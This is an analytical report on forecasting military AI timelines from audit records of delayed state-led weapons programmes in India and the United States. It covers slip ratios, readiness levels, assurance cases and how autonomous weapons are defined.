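# What state-led indigenous defence programmes predict about military AI timelines

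## State-led weapons programmes and how they proceed

A state-led indigenous defence programme is a weapons project in which the state sets the requirement, directs the design at home and is the main buyer. Countries run such programmes mostly because they do not want to depend on foreign suppliers. India used this approach for its Tejas fighter and Arjun tank, as did South Korea and Turkey for their newer fighters. Governments set a completion date when they approve a programme, and they have often missed it, sometimes by many years.

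Defence ministries now set dates for military AI. If states have often missed the dates for their own aircraft, tanks and missiles, they may miss these too. To forecast from that record, a forecaster has to know how a weapons programme works, because delays can arise at several stages and in several organisations.

### Who does what in India

One of India's armed services writes the requirement, a document stating what the system must do. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), a network of government laboratories, designs the system and builds prototypes. A state-owned company then manufactures it, with Hindustan Aeronautics making aircraft and Bharat Electronics making radars. The Ministry of Defence, which controls DRDO and the state companies, approves the budget and the completion date. Finally, the service tests the product and accepts or rejects it.

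India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), traced one project through these steps in *Report No. 38 of 2015 (Air Force)*. The air force issued its requirement for the Rohini, a truck-mounted radar that tracks aircraft up to 150 km away, in August 2003. The ministry approved the project that November and gave a DRDO laboratory in Bengaluru 36 months to complete it. The laboratory finished the radar in August 2007. The air force tested it in February and March 2008 and recommended it for service. By the end of 2014, Bharat Electronics had delivered 36 of the 37 radars ordered.

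The armed services can decline a system developed for them. DRDO's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics developed a security system called Meghdoot for the air force, which had not accepted it by July 2015. Joshi writes in *Embracing Reform* that the services have generally been unimpressed by DRDO's products and have relied on imports for their most advanced equipment. DRDO was founded in 1958, but its most ambitious work began in the early 1980s, with a tank, a light combat aircraft (later named Tejas) and a family of guided missiles.

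Weapons that India classes as indigenous can contain foreign parts. The Tejas, for example, has an American engine. Under the 2020 procurement rules, the ministry gives first priority to equipment that Indian organisations have designed, developed and manufactured, which must have at least 50 per cent Indian content (Dwivedi, 2025, *India's Quest for Self-Reliance in Defence Sector*). Draft rules from February 2026 would raise that minimum to 60 per cent (News On AIR, 2026).

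India barred private firms from making arms until 2001, and they now have a growing part in the industry. In May 2026 the ministry invited three bidders to build five flying prototypes of a stealth fighter, the Advanced Medium Combat Aircraft. Two are private companies or groups led by private companies, and the third is a partnership between the private firm Larsen & Toubro and Bharat Electronics. Kumar, Khan and Mishra (2026), in *The road to somewhere*, take this as evidence that the ministry will trust private industry with a major project. The state is still the customer. Business Standard's *Buying arms faster* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the defence secretary, Rajesh Kumar Singh, told manufacturers to expect $20 billion to $25 billion a year in modernisation spending over the next decade, with 75 per cent reserved for Indian industry. Mukherjee (2026), in *A Halting Turn*,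 notes that private companies with a deployable product still face slow, process-driven procurement. More private manufacturing would not by itself change who writes the requirements or runs the trials.

### How other countries divide the work

The United States is a mixed case. The Department of Defense writes the requirements, pays for development and oversees each programme, but private companies do most of the design and nearly all of the building. Kumar and colleagues count five major contractors, down from more than 50 during the Cold War.

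China is closer to India, with more of the work in state hands. Nine state-owned companies and one research institute supply almost all the Chinese military's equipment, although private firms may now sell to those companies. In South Korea, a government procurement agency runs the KF-21 fighter programme and Korea Aerospace Industries, a listed company, builds the aircraft. In Turkey, a government agency and the state-controlled company Turkish Aerospace are developing a fighter called KAAN. Dwivedi points out that both programmes started at almost the same time as India's stealth fighter and have already flown prototypes, which is a reason not to assume that every state-led programme will go the way India's has.

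### The stages of a programme

The names differ from country to country, but the order of work is much the same.

1. Requirement. The service writes down what it needs. For the Aslesha, a light radar for difficult terrain, the Indian air force wanted a range of 50 km and a set that could travel by animal cart, truck or helicopter.
2. Technology development. Engineers work on the parts of the design that nobody has yet made to work. DRDO does some of this in separate "technology demonstration" projects, which, as the auditor explains in CAG's *Project Management in Armament Research and Development Establishment* (2011), are meant to supply later projects that answer a service's stated requirement.
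3. Integration. Engineers make separately built parts work together as one system, and the service makes the system work with the rest of its equipment. One DRDO laboratory built a mask to protect aircrew from chemical and biological agents, but could test it properly only together with the gloves, boots and suit that other laboratories were still developing.
4. Developmental test. The builder and the programme office check the design against its specification. DRDO's prototype aircrew helmets, for example, went through a wind blast of 600 knots in Bengaluru, and then, because the air force asked for it, through a further blast test in France.
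5. Operational test. Ordinary military users try the system under realistic conditions. The air force team that tried the Aslesha recommended it but asked for improvements to the power supply, the sensor head and the commander's display.
6. Initial operational capability (IOC). The service declares that a first unit can use the system.
7. Production. The factory builds the system in quantity. In July 2026, for instance, India's Defence Acquisition Council, the ministry's senior purchasing committee, cleared a proposal to buy 2,300 Indian-made portable anti-tank missiles with 100 launchers, according to Rana (2026), in *First DAC under new military leadership clears Rs 52,000 crore buys*.

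In real programmes, the stages on the list can overlap. Some production normally comes before IOC, since a unit needs equipment before it can declare itself ready. The Indian air force placed its first order for Rohini radars in March 2006, well over a year before the laboratory finished developing them.

DRDO also runs "mission mode" projects, which are supposed to skip most of the second stage. It runs them for a definite user and to a fixed date, on the assumption that the technology already exists, and expects to finish them in under five years. These projects are the fairest test of whether a state laboratory can meet its deadlines, because it cannot easily blame delays on basic research.

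Software programmes fit this sequence less well. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, contrasts linear and iterative development in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). In linear development, the customer fixes the requirements at the start and measures the programme against a baseline of cost, schedule and performance. In iterative development, the team gives users a first usable version early, then revises both the product and the requirements in repeated cycles. GAO wants the Pentagon to use iterative development much more. Iterative development also makes forecasting harder, because a programme that delivers a little at a time has no single obvious finishing date, and an early version can count as "delivered" while lacking most of what the service wanted.

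### Technology readiness levels

Programme managers in many countries rate how proven a technology is on a scale from 1 to 9, called the technology readiness level (TRL). The table paraphrases GAO's definitions.

| Level | What has happened so far |
|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists have observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | Someone has proposed a practical use, still speculative |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory studies support the separate critical elements |
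| 4 | Basic components work together in a laboratory, in rough form |
| 5 | Components work with realistic supporting parts in a simulated environment |
| 6 | A representative prototype works in a relevant environment, such as a realistic simulation |
| 7 | A prototype close to the planned system works in an operational environment, for example in an aircraft |
| 8 | The actual system works in its final form under expected conditions |
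| 9 | The actual system works on missions, or in operational tests that reproduce them |

Technology readiness level 8 corresponds roughly to the end of developmental testing, and level 9 to success in operational testing. A system shown in a public demonstration is usually at level 6 or 7.

The levels also affect how India buys. Under the draft 2026 rules, as Pant and K describe them, a technology at levels 1 to 5 goes into the ministry's development categories, while a technology at levels 5 to 9 can enter the main category for buying Indian designs. A rating that is too high could therefore move a project into a purchasing category before it is ready.

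Technology readiness levels (TRLs) have two limits that matter for AI. They rate one technology at a time, so an aircraft can combine an engine at level 9 with a radar at level 5. Each level also applies only to the conditions of the test, so software that reliably recognises vehicles in desert imagery does not automatically have the same level for snow-covered forest.

### Slippage and the slip ratio

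Slippage is delay past the date first promised. The slip ratio puts it in proportion:

slip ratio = actual duration ÷ first planned duration

A ratio of 1 means the work finished on time, and a ratio of 2 means it took twice as long as planned. The Rohini laboratory had 36 months and took 45, so the slippage was nine months and the ratio was 45 ÷ 36 = 1.25.

Delays need to be measured against a programme's first completion date, because revised dates can hide them. The ministry had extended the Rohini's completion date to August 2007, and the laboratory finished that month, so the project was on time by the revised date. GAO avoids this problem by continuing to compare restructured American programmes with their original estimates.

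The planned and actual durations also have to end at the same event. The Rohini radar's planned 36 months covered only development, because the ministry later approved the air force's trials as a separate project. Those trials ended 52 months after the original approval. Dividing 52 by 36 would be wrong because the plan did not include trials, but the development ratio of 1.25 does not measure the delay in getting a usable radar. A project that is still running has only a minimum ratio, which rises every month after the planned date.

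### Three kinds of military AI

"Military AI" covers products that have little in common as engineering projects, and a date for one is weak evidence about another.

Decision-support software helps people analyse and decide. It might pick out vehicles in satellite images, merge reports from many sensors or suggest which threat to deal with first, and a person then decides whether to act on the result. It needs little new hardware. Once the software is written, most of the remaining work is connecting it to military data and secure networks, and testing whether staff officers make better decisions with it.

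Onboard autonomy is software that steers, navigates or selects targets for a drone, ship or ground vehicle. Engineers have to develop it together with sensors, radios and the craft itself, which makes it what GAO calls a cyber-physical system. It goes through every stage in the list above, so the record of aircraft and missiles applies to it most directly.

Agents built on general-purpose models are the newest of the three. A general-purpose model is an AI system, such as a large language model, that a company has trained for many uses. An agent uses such a model to carry out a series of steps towards a goal that a person has set, operating other software along the way. It might draft a supply plan, check it against stock records and place the orders. The state did not set the requirement for the model or direct its design, and the company that made it may replace it within months, so these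 projects meet only part of the definition of a state-led programme. The record of older programmes is of little use for predicting when the model will be good enough. It is more useful for understanding the work left to the state, which is to connect the model to military systems, test it and decide whether to accept it.

The categories overlap (an agent could plan the flights of autonomous drones), but anyone judging an official date should ask which one it refers to. There is little direct evidence from India so far. Rahul Bhonsle, a retired brigadier, told Kumar and colleagues that on AI and data-centric warfare the country was still "in the first stage of developing the concept and the doctrine". The same institutions do, however, have a long record of conventional projects.

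### Why the evidence comes from auditors

Ministries and manufacturers readily announce new dates but seldom mention the old ones. Auditors can request and compare the original approval letter, trial reports and closing papers. For the 2015 report, CAG staff worked at the laboratories, DRDO headquarters and air force headquarters between August and October 2014, sent DRDO a draft, and printed its objections alongside their findings. Readers can see where the two sides disagree about the cause of a delay, though they usually agree on the dates.

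India's auditor, the CAG, is especially useful because it often examines a whole group of projects at once. Its *Report No. 35 of 2014 (Defence Services)* (2014) covered every unclassified project of certain types that two vehicle laboratories had closed over 15 years. An investigation of a single notorious project can show what went wrong but not how common the problem is. India also has more to audit than most countries, since the laboratories, the state companies and the customer all belong to the government. Under Article 151 of the constitution, the CAG sends its reports to the president, who lays them before Parliament, as ThePrint explains, and they then become public. GAO reports on American programmes every year, though it takes much of its data from the programme offices. China publishes nothing comparable about its arms makers.

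For its 2015 report, the CAG selected only projects that were complete or past their original completion date, which excluded any project still running on schedule. The eight unfinished projects among the 14 it examined were therefore all late. This selection does not make the findings wrong, but it does make the group look worse than the laboratories' work as a whole.

Officials mask sensitive passages in defence audit reports before they reach Parliament, according to The Wire's *Restricting access to defence audit reports*. Business Standard's *Omission and commission* reported that Rajiv Mehrishi, who headed the CAG from September 2017 to August 2020, presented eight defence reports to Parliament but kept them off the CAG's website, on the grounds that people in Washington, Beijing and Islamabad might be reading. Anyone who compiles a delay record from the website alone may be missing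 those years.

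## Choosing the event to forecast

When a defence ministry promises to field a system by a certain date, it can mean any of several events, which may fall years apart. The US Army planned to field its first hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, by the end of 2025. In January 2026 it acknowledged that it had missed the date, according to Bloomberg's *Army Hypersonic Missile Fielding Falters on Missed Deadline* (2026). The unit responsible for the weapon had finished its training, but the missile was not ready for use. Whether a forecast for the end of 2025 was right therefore depends on whether it was for a trained unit or a usable missile.

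The choice of event also changes the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past projects. The share of projects that satisfied the armed service can be much lower than the share that a laboratory finished.

### From demonstration to assurance

The table lists seven events that people commonly call "fielding" or "having" a system.

| Event | What has happened | What would confirm it |
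|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | The system has worked in a trial or a public showing | Video, a press release or a trial report |
| Contracted for production | The customer has ordered it in quantity | A published contract |
| Delivered | Units have received it | Delivery records or an auditor's count |
| Declared at IOC | The service says that a first unit can use it | An official statement |
| Used in operations | Forces have used it on a real mission | Official or press accounts |
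| Reliably fielded | Ordinary units use it routinely, and it performs as required | Operational test results and units' failure records |
| Assured | Current evidence shows that it behaves acceptably in the conditions where units use it | An up-to-date assurance case, explained below |

An announcement is usually enough to tell whether any of the events down to "used in operations" has happened. To confirm reliable fielding or assurance, someone has to measure how the system performs over time and publish the results.

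Ordinary units cannot use a system that nobody has delivered, so the probability of reliable fielding by 2030 cannot be higher than the probability of delivery by 2030. Forecasts of 60 per cent for reliable fielding and 50 per cent for delivery would therefore be inconsistent. There is no such limit between IOC and use in operations, because forces sometimes take a system to war before anyone has declared it ready.

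A forecaster also cannot infer assurance from use. American forces used AI in operations in Venezuela and Iran while the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons had no protocols for testing AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Developers and units may still have run their own checks. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the same worry from a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, though as a warning rather than a measurement.

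The dates for decision-support software are the most likely to depart from the order in the table, because a unit can start using software without waiting for a factory. An autonomous drone has to be built first, so its dates should stay closer to that order.

### Projects closed as successes

India's auditor found that defence projects declared successful did not always do what the user asked for. Its report *Management and Outcome of Mission Mode Projects in DRDO* reached Parliament on 22 December 2022, according to IMR Media. DRDO declared 86 mission mode projects successful between January 2010 and December 2019, but 20 of them (23 per cent) had missed one or more key objectives, according to ThePrint's *CAG slams DRDO for delays*. Those 20 had cost 1,074.67 crore rupees (a crore is ten million).

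A laboratory that reaches its completion date with an objective unmet can ask for more time, which puts a delay on the record. In these 20 cases DRDO closed the projects as successful instead of asking for an extension. The auditor also found that DRDO had started 15 new projects, costing 516.61 crore rupees, to meet objectives missed in earlier projects it had closed as successes. One project that DRDO declared successful in this way was ALTAS, a sonar that a warship tows to find submarines. It had failed to meet some of its parameters, as IMR Media also reported.

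Closing a project before it meets all its objectives can hide much of the delay. Suppose a laboratory has 48 months to build a sonar with six key objectives. It closes the project as a success after 60 months with five of them met, which gives a slip ratio of 60 ÷ 48 = 1.25. It then starts a 24-month project for the missing objective and finishes in 30 months, which is also a ratio of 1.25. The files show two moderately late projects, but the navy waited 90 months for all six objectives, which were due in 48, a ratio of about 1.9.

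Anyone using the 86 projects as a reference class should therefore decide whether the event is "DRDO declared success" or "the project met its key objectives". At most 66 of the 86 met their key objectives. Even 66 may overstate how many were fielded, because the auditor checked projects against the objectives in their own proposals, and a project can meet those and still produce something that no unit uses.

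The Comptroller and Auditor General of India (CAG, 2012) had proposed a stricter test in an earlier report on army laboratories. Under that test, a project to build equipment for a service succeeds when users accept the equipment after satisfactory trials, and a project to develop a technology succeeds when a later equipment project uses it. The results look much worse by the users' standard. Of the 14 air force projects in the 2015 audit, six had finished, and CAG found that only one of those, the Rohini radar, had met the air force's requirements to its satisfaction. Six projects are too few to give a reliable rate, and CAG had not picked them at random, but the gap between finishing and satisfying the customer is large.

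### What it takes to call a system assured

An assurance case is the usual way to set out why people should trust a system. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe its three parts. The claims are what must be true for the system to be acceptable in its intended use. The evidence is what people have observed of the system that bears on those claims. The argument is the reasoning for why evidence from tests supports a claim about the system as units will use it.

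Take, as an invented example, software that marks armoured vehicles in video from a small army drone.

- **Claim:** In daylight, over desert, from below 1,000 metres, the software marks at least 90 per cent of the armoured vehicles in view.
- **Evidence:** In trials, ordinary soldiers flew the drone past 300 vehicles and the software marked 282, or 94 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 91 and 96 per cent.
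- **Argument:** The trials used the same camera, heights, terrain and types of vehicle that the unit will meet, and the unit will run the same version of the software.

If the army then sends the drone to a snowy forest, the 94 per cent is still correct, but the argument fails because it depended on desert conditions. It also fails if the supplier updates the software or the enemy covers its vehicles with netting that was not in the trials. The system may still work well, but nobody has grounds for saying so until someone tests it again or finds a good reason why the old trials still apply.

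Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the assurance argument is the weak point for AI agents. Agents can choose their own sources and tools while running, and many keep a memory, so the agent a unit uses in March may behave differently from the one testers examined in January, even if nobody has announced a change. They think developers can still support narrow claims, such as claims about a bounded mission, but that some of the evidence has to come from monitoring the system in service. Officials then have to decide repeatedly whether to keep the system in service.

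Once units have received a system, it stays delivered, but its assurance can lapse. "Will it be assured by 2030?" is therefore ambiguous, because a system could be assured for one month in 2028 and never again. "Will it be assured on 1 January 2030?" avoids the problem by fixing the date.

The forecast question should also specify the operating conditions. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), reliability means performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions". Robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. By those definitions, the drone software is reliable over desert, but nobody yet knows how robust it is.

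### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A forecast can also go wrong because people disagree about what the system is. The Department of Defense issued the main American rules, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*). The 2012 text defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists at the time). The current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023.

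The argument over terms became public in February 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). How clear the limit on weapons is depends on how clearly "fully autonomous" is defined.

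On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. Two proposals show what is at stake:

- Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that people have been running different terms together, and that the Pentagon should tighten the existing definitions and keep their structure.
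- CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from a Washington think tank, calls for a larger change. It would treat the software that runs the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, and change the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon to fit.

Suppose a program finds a truck in drone video, matches it to the nearest launcher and sends an officer a finished strike order to approve. This is not an autonomous weapon under the 2012 wording, because a person must approve the strike, but it might be one under a definition based on the software. A question such as "Will the United States field an autonomous weapon by 2028?" could then have opposite answers given the same facts. Senator Gallego (2026) avoided the problem in a letter about the rewrite by asking about friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations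 alike.

The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published an update by early December. If it has not finished one, a 90-day job has already taken 183 days, a slip ratio of at least 2. But the Pentagon may have finished the update without announcing it, and the president also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum on the same timetable.

Congress may change the rules as well. On 5 June, the same day as the president's order, the House Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would require the Pentagon to update the directive. A Senate panel has approved fuller rules, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called their path to final passage uncertain. Because the definition may be revised, a forecaster should copy it into the question or name the dated version that applies, for example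 "as defined in the directive of 25 January 2023", so that the question still means the same thing in 2030.

### Press releases and replaced dates

The more common of two recurring errors in these forecasts is to accept a press release as proof that a system is in use. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced the launch of Agent Network, a set of AI agents meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. As Richard and colleagues point out, the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" during development and fielding. Most of that work was therefore still to come on the day of the launch, and a reader who recorded "AI agents in use, June 2026" would have been treating a plan as a result. The announcement is good evidence that the project exists and that the Pentagon has committed to testing it.

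The other error is to let a revised date replace the first one, which would make the late Rohini radar look punctual. Indian officials sometimes revised a project's completion date after the old one had passed, according to ThePrint's *How DRDO's massive project delays cost armed forces*. The same error is easy to make with the American hypersonic missile. The army had missed an earlier deadline before it missed the one at the end of 2025, so counting only from the later deadline makes the programme look just weeks late in January 2026.

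Revised dates are still useful because they often contain new information about the work, and a forecaster estimating when a system will arrive should take them into account. When an official first makes a promise, it helps to record the exact event, the date promised for it and the date of the promise, so that the original date is not lost.

### Two questions about one command

The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command is a good case to practise on because its dates are too new to have been revised. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a single headquarters to speed up the military's use of drones and robots. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will also set up its own component of the command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets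 near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set initial operational capability (IOC) for 1 October 2027. That date is for a headquarters, so meeting it would be little evidence that any drone works.

An announcement could settle this question:

> Will the US Department of Defense publicly state, on or before 1 October 2027, that the Autonomous Warfare Command has reached initial operational capability?

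The forecaster should say in advance whether a "partial" initial operational capability (IOC) counts, and whether a renamed command would. A new command of this type normally needs an act of Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if no law came. The Pentagon could therefore declare IOC on time with a much weaker command than the one Hegseth described, and the answer would still be yes.

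Only evidence of performance could settle this one:

> On 1 October 2027, will ordinary units be routinely using at least one type of uncrewed system supplied through the command, and will that system meet its written requirement, according to operational test results or official audit findings published by 1 October 2028?

The question has two dates because testers and auditors publish late. It also needs a rule for what happens if they publish nothing. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the directive's review process for any particular weapon. If a lack of published evidence counts as "no", the forecaster is partly predicting whether the results will be kept secret. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a system performs as required and, if it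 does, a 50 per cent chance that anyone publishes the proof. The probability of a "yes" is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. If the question is instead cancelled when nothing is published, the forecast stays at 40 per cent, but the forecaster may never learn whether it was right.

The memo also required the project's leaders to send guidance to the forces by 4 December 2026, consult Congress by 31 December and put forward a commander by 7 January 2027. Meeting these deadlines would make an on-time declaration more likely, but would be almost no evidence of how well the drones perform.

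The slip ratio can be calculated for the announcement question too. The promised IOC is 12 months after Hegseth's speech, so a declaration on 1 April 2028, 18 months after the speech, would give a ratio of 18 ÷ 12 = 1.5. The performance question has no slip ratio because the memo, as Vincent describes it, sets no date by which the command's systems have to work.

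## How late state-led programmes have run

India's defence laboratories missed the first completion date in about two-thirds of their mission mode projects, and more than a quarter of the projects took at least twice as long as planned. These rates come from the same 2022 CAG audit that found DRDO had closed projects as successes despite unmet objectives. They are a good starting point for a forecast because mission mode projects rely on proven technology, as the Lokmat Times noted, and so should be easy to schedule.

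### The 178 mission mode projects

The audit covered 103 projects that DRDO had closed between 2010 and 2019 and 75 that were still running. ThePrint reports that 119 of the 178, or 67 per cent, missed their original schedules. The delays ranged from 16 to 500 per cent of the planned time. In 49 projects the delay was at least as long as the original schedule.

A delay of 16 per cent is a slip ratio of 1.16, and a delay of 500 per cent is a ratio of 6. The projects divide as follows:

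| Slip ratio | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No delay recorded | 59 | 33% |
| Late, but below 2 | 70 | 39% |
| 2 or more | 49 | 28% |

The median project falls in the middle row, so its ratio was between 1.16 and 2. At that ratio, a project scheduled to take four years would finish between about eight months and four years late.

Some cases were far worse than the median. The ministry approved HELINA, an anti-tank missile for helicopters, in 2008 with a deadline of December 2010. DRDO had not delivered it by August 2021, which gives a ratio of more than 4.5. Ratios this high are easier to reach when the first schedule is short. A five-year delay gives a ratio of 6 on a one-year plan but only 2 on a five-year plan, so a forecaster should look at the planned length as well as the ratio.

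A laboratory can lose its customer even when the ratio is small. In October 2008 the ministry approved a navigation system for submarines, due in five years. DRDO extended the deadline by a year and missed the new date too. In January 2015, 75 months after approval, DRDO learned that the delay had forced the navy to fit an imported system. The ratio at that point was only 1.25, the same as for the Rohini radar, which the air force accepted.

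Of the 119 late projects, 68 (57 per cent) missed their first revised date as well. Fifty-one projects asked for a single extension, 39 for two, 23 for three to five, and six for six or seven. Of the 68 that asked for a second extension, 29 (43 per cent) went on to ask for a third. Both percentages are minimums, because some of the projects were still running when the auditors counted. When an Indian project that is already late gets a new completion date, forecasters should expect it to miss that date too, unless there is good evidence that little work remains.

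The official dates also gave little warning of delays. In 52 cases DRDO began the extension procedure only after the completion date had passed, so the files would have shown the project on schedule until then. In 11 projects, work continued without an approved extension. The CAG concluded that DRDO set initial completion dates by a flawed method and routinely extended them.

One of the 178 projects, an uncrewed aircraft, is close to military AI. In February 2011 the ministry approved a medium-altitude, long-endurance drone and gave DRDO 66 months to develop it. DRDO extended the deadline five times, up to 2020, and in November 2020 moved it again, to August 2023. Finishing then would have taken 150 months, 2.3 times the original schedule. The approved cost rose by only about 16 per cent, so a project's budget can look healthy while its schedule doubles. By August 2020 DRDO had flown the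 drone 110 times in trials, and it still did not meet the requirement.

### Delay before the clock starts

The delay figures begin on the day the ministry approves a project, but the armed service may have been waiting for years by then. The auditors examined this earlier period for 40 of the 75 running projects and found abnormal delays in 31, according to ThePrint's *‘Abnormal delays’ by DRDO drove defence forces to import key technology*. DRDO is supposed to submit a proposal within 16 weeks of the user's request. BW Defence's *Instead Of 16, DRDO Took 17 To 569 Weeks To Submit Proposals* reports that it took between 17 and 569 weeks (nearly 11 years) for 29 projects.

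A slip ratio leaves out the time between a service's request and the project's approval. If a service asks for a sensor in 2020, the ministry approves a four-year project in 2024 and the laboratory finishes in 2028, the ratio is 1, although the service has waited eight years. A forecast that starts from a new military AI requirement with no approved project needs to add the wait for approval separately.

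### How often the armed services used the result

A DRDO project ends when the laboratory closes it, so the 2022 delay figures don't measure how often a service got something it went on to use. The CAG's older audits of particular laboratories are better for that. CAG's *Report No. 16 of 2012-13* (2012) examined 19 projects that DRDO's army engineering laboratory had closed over 15 years, all undertaken to meet a service's stated requirement. CAG (2014) made the same kind of count for two vehicle laboratories and included 51 technology demonstrations. The table adds the auditor's 2011 report on the armament laboratory and its 2015 report on air force projects.

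| Audit | Projects examined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Armament laboratory, 2011 | 46 closed | 13 went into production |
| Army engineering laboratory, 2012 | 19 closed | 3 went into production, 2 partly met the requirement, users did not accept the other 14 |
| Two vehicle laboratories, 2014 | 51 closed technology demonstrations | 15 supplied technology to a project for a service |
| Air force projects, 2015 | 14, either complete or overdue | All late, 1 satisfied the air force |

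Of the 65 closed projects at the armament and engineering laboratories, 16 went into production, or about a quarter. The armament laboratory's rate was 28 per cent and the engineering laboratory's was 16 per cent, but the samples are small. Allowing for chance, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 43 per cent for the armament laboratory and from about 6 to 38 per cent for the engineering laboratory. These ranges overlap too much to justify treating one laboratory as better than the other.

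These results are old, and most come from army equipment. "Went into production" also suits guns better than decision-support software, for which the nearest equivalent would be adoption by units outside the trial. Still, a forecaster who allowed for delays but assumed every project would eventually reach users would have been wrong about most projects at these two laboratories.

Only 29 per cent of the Indian vehicle laboratories' technology demonstrations contributed to a project for one of the armed services. This is a particular warning for AI prototypes, because a ministry that announces a successful demonstration of an autonomous vehicle has reached the stage where most of these technologies stopped.

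The CAG also reported that 87 per cent of projects at naval laboratories ran late. That figure deserves less weight than the others until a forecaster knows how many projects it covers and how the auditors chose them.

### The American record

The GAO assessment of July 2026 covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes. Seventy-five are major programmes in development or production, 23 are on a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, and six have not formally started. GAO reports how long programmes take from their start to initial operational capability (IOC), but not what share missed their first date, so readers cannot calculate a slip ratio from its averages.

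Of the 75 major programmes, 43 had reached initial operational capability, after an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 had not, and their offices expected to take an average of 149 months, or about 12.4 years. The other 15 had no reported date or a classified one. The 149-month average is a forecast and will probably grow. It is close to GAO's headline average of just over 12 years to deliver a capability.

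GAO left six programmes out of that average because they had not set a new date, and most of them had already had long delays. If those six took 200 months each, an invented but plausible figure, the average for the unfinished programmes would rise from 149 months to about 162.

Official IOC dates slipped less than the work leading up to them. Only two programmes formally delayed IOC by more than a year in the latest assessment, compared with six the year before. Eight others postponed steps required before IOC, such as operational testing or the decision to start full production, without changing their IOC dates. If a programme plans to start operational testing 24 months before IOC but starts a year late and keeps the same IOC date, testers have 12 months to do 24 months' work. GAO expects more delays as a result.

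The official date for the Columbia submarine's initial operational capability has slipped by six months, but the programme estimates that the first boat is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery. Someone forecasting from official dates should check the interim milestones first, because they tend to slip before the official dates do.

The middle tier of acquisition is more relevant to AI because it is meant to be fast, and a programme on this route should finish within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 had immature technology when they entered, meaning technology readiness level 6 or lower (5 or lower for satellites). Some were at level 3 or 4. Of eight such programmes still on the route, seven have technology that needs more development before it can be fielded.

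The real number of programmes that started with immature technologies may be higher, because 11 programmes since 2018 have begun without identifying their critical technologies, the new ones that the whole system depends on. The army did not identify them for its XM30 infantry vehicle until seven years after the programme joined the route, when it found that several were immature.

The F-15EX fighter started with its critical technologies at readiness level 7 or higher and went into full production within five years. This is a favourable case because the F-15EX updates an aircraft that first flew in 1972. Even so, the comparison suggests checking how ready the technology is before trusting a five-year promise. Of the four programmes that took the route for fielding a system directly, without a prototyping stage, only one has fully moved into production.

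### Four distortions in the figures

Unfinished projects make a record look better than it is, because a project cannot miss a date that has not arrived. In the 2022 Indian audit, 59 projects had no recorded delay, but some of those were among the 75 still running. If *n* of them had not yet reached their first date, the late share among projects that had reached it is:

share late = 119 ÷ (178 − *n*)

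The share of late projects is 67 per cent if *n* is zero, 75 per cent if *n* is 20, and 86 per cent if *n* is 40. The published 67 per cent is therefore the lowest figure that the audit supports. The count of 49 projects that at least doubled their schedules is also a minimum, because some of the running projects may have passed that point later.

The safest method is to count every project whose first deadline has passed, whether or not it has closed, and no others. The Indian government's later count does not do this. The government told Parliament that 23 of 55 mission mode projects, or 42 per cent, were behind schedule, according to The Wire's *Nearly Half of DRDO's Mission Mode Projects Delayed, Govt Tells Rajya Sabha*. The drop from 67 per cent may not mean that projects have become more punctual. A list of current projects includes recent ones that have had no time to be late, which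 lowers the share of late projects, but late projects also stay on the list longer than punctual ones, which raises it. The count alone does not show which effect is stronger.

The 132-month average covers only programmes that reached IOC, and leaving out cancelled ones distorts it. GAO's latest assessment lists three programmes that the Pentagon had ended or was about to end, none of which count towards the average. The M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle, had spent over seven years in development, and the Constellation frigate over five. The navy cut the frigate order from 20 ships to two. OCX, the ground control system for GPS satellites, had taken more than 13 years and $7 billion when the air force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025.

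A cancelled project can even look like an early success in a list of planned and actual end dates. The navy's air-launched hypersonic anti-ship missile project finished its work on the middle tier ahead of schedule but delivered no capability.

India's figures should be read with the same care, because DRDO declared 86 of the 103 closed mission mode projects successful and the other 17 ended some other way. If 15 of 100 new programmes were cancelled and 50 delivered by a certain date, 59 per cent of the 85 survivors would have delivered by then. But a new programme's chance of delivering by that date would be 50 per cent, because nobody can know at the start whether the ministry will cancel it.

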